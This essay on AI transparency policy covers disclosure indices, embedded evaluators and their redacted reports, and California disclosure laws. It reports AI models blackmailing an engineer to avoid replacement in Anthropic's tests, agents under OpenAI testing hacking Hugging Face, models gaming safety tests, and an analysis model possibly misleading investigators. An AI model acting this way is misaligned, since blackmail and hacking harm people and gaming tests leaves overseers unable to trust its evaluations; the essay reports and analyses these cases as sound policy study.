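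Under the European Union's AI Act, different readers get different information. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and give fuller information to regulators and to companies that build products on their models. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. A company building a product may be the reader most like Brandeis's investor, since it needs the information to decide what to buy and can choose another supplier.

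### How much developers publish

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers make public. Bommasani and colleagues launched it in 2023 with 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and what happens after release. Two researchers independently score each company, then settle any differences. The company can contest the result before publication.

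*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives companies an average score of about 41. The average was 37 in 2023, when the researchers collected public information on ten companies, and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest result so far, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index, published that December, is still the latest edition.

The researchers changed their methods before both the sharp rise and the later fall in these averages, so the scores are not directly comparable. In 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, which could include facts the companies had never published before. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of that year's rise therefore came from the index prompting disclosure, which is a real effect but does not show that developers had become more open on their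 own.

In 2025 Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, altered 36 and kept nine unchanged. Some of the new ones were harder to satisfy. For example, a developer could once earn a point for vaguely describing a model's abilities, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. Only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14, so the researchers gathered the information on the other six companies they assessed themselves.

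The companies changed as well. Stanford CRFM's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists the four newcomers' scores as 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. The other nine companies averaged about 49, down from about 55 in 2024. Their average therefore fell by roughly six points, not seventeen, and stricter indicators could account for some or all of that drop.

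Particular cases provide better evidence of backsliding. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still had one of the highest scores. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. These drops are hard to attribute to the new indicators alone, because IBM's and Writer's scores improved.

The 2025 scores are more useful for comparing companies and subjects within that year. Developers disclosed least about what went into their models, averaging about 9 points out of 34. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned three points or fewer in that part. Most companies published extensive test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure, so readers of a system card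 cannot be sure what some of the scores mean.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy, which would fit the theory that disclosure works best when it affects a sale. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect these large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one.

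## Why publication alone may not make AI developers safer

Brandeis wanted bankers to publish a single figure in dollars. An AI developer's account of its own safety is much harder to check, because the developer runs the tests on its own computers and treats much of the detail as a trade secret. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. These "embedded" evaluators could see what the public cannot and report on it. Within weeks, evaluators and companies were negotiating over who would decide what the reports contained.

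### Who decides what evaluators publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both privately sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person told Reuters that the secrets a company most wants to protect can overlap with the facts an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

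*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes the companies' responses. Anthropic said the account did not fit all its work. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve newer evaluators' reports until they had learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

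An example followed in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that evidence was redacted, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and roughly how much evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether the evidence supports those conclusions.

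Anthropic may have had more than one motive for the redactions. It has an obvious commercial reason to keep its methods from competitors. Amodei had also called on the whole industry to slow down, and publishing ways to speed up AI research would work against that.

METR's access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report still brought out something that the public version had not. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. The public one said research had accelerated, but "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private one added that the true factor might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's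 leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate on that indicator, but it left out how close the factor was to 2 and how unsure Anthropic had been.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of the work essential. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests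 to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest.

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agreed. The right to report a refusal is still quite valuable, because readers who don't know that something was cut from a report will trust it too much.

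These rights depend on agreements with companies that choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own equity in the company or depend on it financially. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund evaluators.

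### Claims too vague to check

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks checking developers' statements is the wrong place to start. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' statements about the danger of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. A model may score well on a safety test only because its training taught it to game the test. She also thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

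Cotra wants evaluators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could judge the evidence for themselves and tell thorough evaluators from those too friendly to the company. Cotra has an interest in this norm because METR would probably do well under it, but that does not affect whether her argument is sound.

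Her example is an investigation she took part in. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days of unpaid work on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including raw reasoning, but could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the investigation. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One noted redaction concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

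The investigators also published the weaknesses of their own work. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Readers who know this can discount the findings accordingly. Cotra thinks anyone who reads the report carefully can interpret it about as well as she can.

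Even this investigation depended heavily on what OpenAI allowed. The original plan was two days on site. OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied most of the transcripts only on the third visit, after finding them with a broader search. The investigators substantially expanded and revised their report both times. If they had stopped after two days, they could have published an honest report that was wrong in places. They had also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate, which an outsider might most want to know.

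Cotra accepts that trade secrets will always force some redactions. In the November assessment of Anthropic, the company removed most of the best evidence, so the report fell far short of her ideal even though the evaluator shared that ideal.

### Who can use the facts

Brandeis dismissed filings that only officials would see, but he could assume that a buyer would understand a commission. Facts about AI are often harder to understand. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out that a model's test results may help a researcher or a customer but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. An investor wants to know about financial risks and a human rights group about a product's effects on people, so one document is unlikely to serve both. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope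 advises it.

An expert official might therefore use a technical report better than the public could. METR's reading of Anthropic's private risk report supports this, since readers of the public version could not have made the same comparison. But METR was free to publish its conclusion, whereas an official who receives a confidential report needs the power to act on it.

The official must also be able to tell whether the report is true. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that make developers describe their training data, and finds a discouraging precedent in food labels, which Brandeis had admired. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, it found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency nevertheless stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions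 over misleading labels.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of their training data, but this may not make them safer. The law names no agency to enforce it, and Shen and colleagues see little AI expertise in the state government. The attorney general can probably sue under a general law on unfair competition, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Outsiders also can't easily check the summaries, because a model can learn from a text without reproducing it.

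The summaries may not contain the facts people need. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book learns almost nothing from a statement that the data included copyrighted works. She would need to ask about that book, and Shen and colleagues found no law that required developers to answer. They argue that legislators should decide what a disclosure is for before deciding what it must contain. Brandeis had done this when he asked for the commission to be disclosed, since he knew which decision the figure was meant to inform.

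### Seeing without the power to act

Brandeis's investor could respond to disclosure by refusing to buy, but the people an AI model endangers may never have been its developer's customers. A cyberattack or an engineered disease could harm people who never used the model, while its customers, who benefit from it, would have little reason to give it up. In the Hugging Face incident, the main model was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no one could have refused to buy it.

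In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), the technology scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that being able to see inside an algorithmic system does not necessarily enable people to understand or govern it. They said disclosure achieves little unless somebody is ready and able to use the information. If misconduct continues after everyone has seen it, people may only become more cynical. They also criticised the expectation that individuals will find the information, interpret it and protect themselves. Even the full code of a system may not explain its effects, which also depend on its data, its users and the organisation that runs it.

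Some readers of AI disclosures do have power, such as business customers, employees and legislators. Cotra adds that outside scientists would bring different incentives to debates about safety standards, because a catastrophe would harm them but they gain much less than company employees from moving fast. Disclosure can still be useful if Ananny and Crawford are right, but when legislators require it, they have a reason to decide who will act on it.

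### Promises a developer writes for itself

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that SB 53 does not require developers to take adequate safety measures. A company could publish a framework stating, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". The law also would not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovered in a model already in use. ARI wants a federal law with minimum standards, an agency that can update them, and emergency powers. It preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature had passed, which barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

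Few companies would want to publish the sentence ARI imagines. A developer that promises more must keep its promise or change it publicly, and ARI accepts that this makes SB 53 a good first step. Published frameworks can also inform later rules. ARI suggests that an agency could base minimum standards on the best practices companies have already adopted. California's choice of disclosure also did not stop Illinois from going further and later requiring audits.

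But a law that punishes broken promises without setting a minimum standard gives developers a reason to make vague promises. If a framework commits a developer to a particular test before every release, the attorney general can fine it for skipping one. A commitment to "appropriate" testing is much harder to break. SB 53 could therefore encourage the imprecision that Cotra complains about.

Disclosure may also change conduct without any pressure from readers. Cotra reports that researchers at AI companies study rivals' system cards and risk reports to learn how those companies train and monitor models, partly because competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share such details in private. But the documents rarely contain enough detail for a rival to copy the methods, and redactions made to protect a company's advantage can remove what a rival would need to make its own models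 safer. Cotra also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. The incidents alone may have prompted this change, without any publicity.

The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute offers a harsher account of why companies favour disclosure, which is that they use openness to look accountable while drawing attention away from their power and conduct. She calls this "transparency-washing", and Shen and colleagues summarise her point as saying that it can create an illusion of substantive change. Warning people about a risk may even make a company feel freer to take it, much as the advisers in the coin-jar experiments exaggerated more once their listeners knew about the conflict of interest.

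The charge is hard to test, because a sincere developer and a cynical one could publish identical system cards. What a company does when disclosure is against its interests is more revealing. Anthropic's record with METR is mixed. It let METR publish the view that its models might have crossed a warning threshold, but in the companion assessment it withheld most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

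### When candour brings bad publicity

A developer that looks hard for dangerous behaviour and publishes what it finds can appear worse than one that does neither. In May 2025 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to expose him, and did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model little choice but to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed".

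A month later, in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic published a similar test of 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. The behaviour was common across the industry, but the May headlines had been about Anthropic, which published it first.

Anthropic was evidently not deterred, but another company might decide to run fewer such tests. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR has acknowledged this danger and suggested that developers could share some findings only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Shen and colleagues describe a similar problem with training data. A developer that admits using copyrighted books may invite a lawsuit that costs far more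 than the penalty for saying nothing.

Making disclosure compulsory removes part of the disadvantage, since no company then stands out for publishing. Some of it remains under SB 53, which requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments, because a developer that investigates less will have less to report. Legislators could require every developer to run the same tests, or have outside evaluators run them. But when Anthropic argued for disclosure, it said that tests soon go out of date.

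### Findings that could help an attacker

Publishing a banker's commission could hurt only the banker, but publishing a newly discovered weakness in encryption, which protects bank payments and private messages, may let an attacker use it before anyone can repair it. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) addressed such a case. The companies had found weaknesses, reported them to the US government and restricted access to the details. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

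The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency wanted both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that others may make the same discoveries, so nobody can count on a few laboratories or one country to contain them.

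Security researchers have long handled this problem by first warning the people who can repair a flaw and publishing the details later. This gives defenders time to fix the flaw without keeping it secret indefinitely. Until then, the public must accept the companies' word that the danger is not immediate. An independent expert with access to the findings could check that claim without revealing them. The NSA has the expertise, but it also breaks codes to gather intelligence, so it may have a reason to want some weaknesses left unrepaired.
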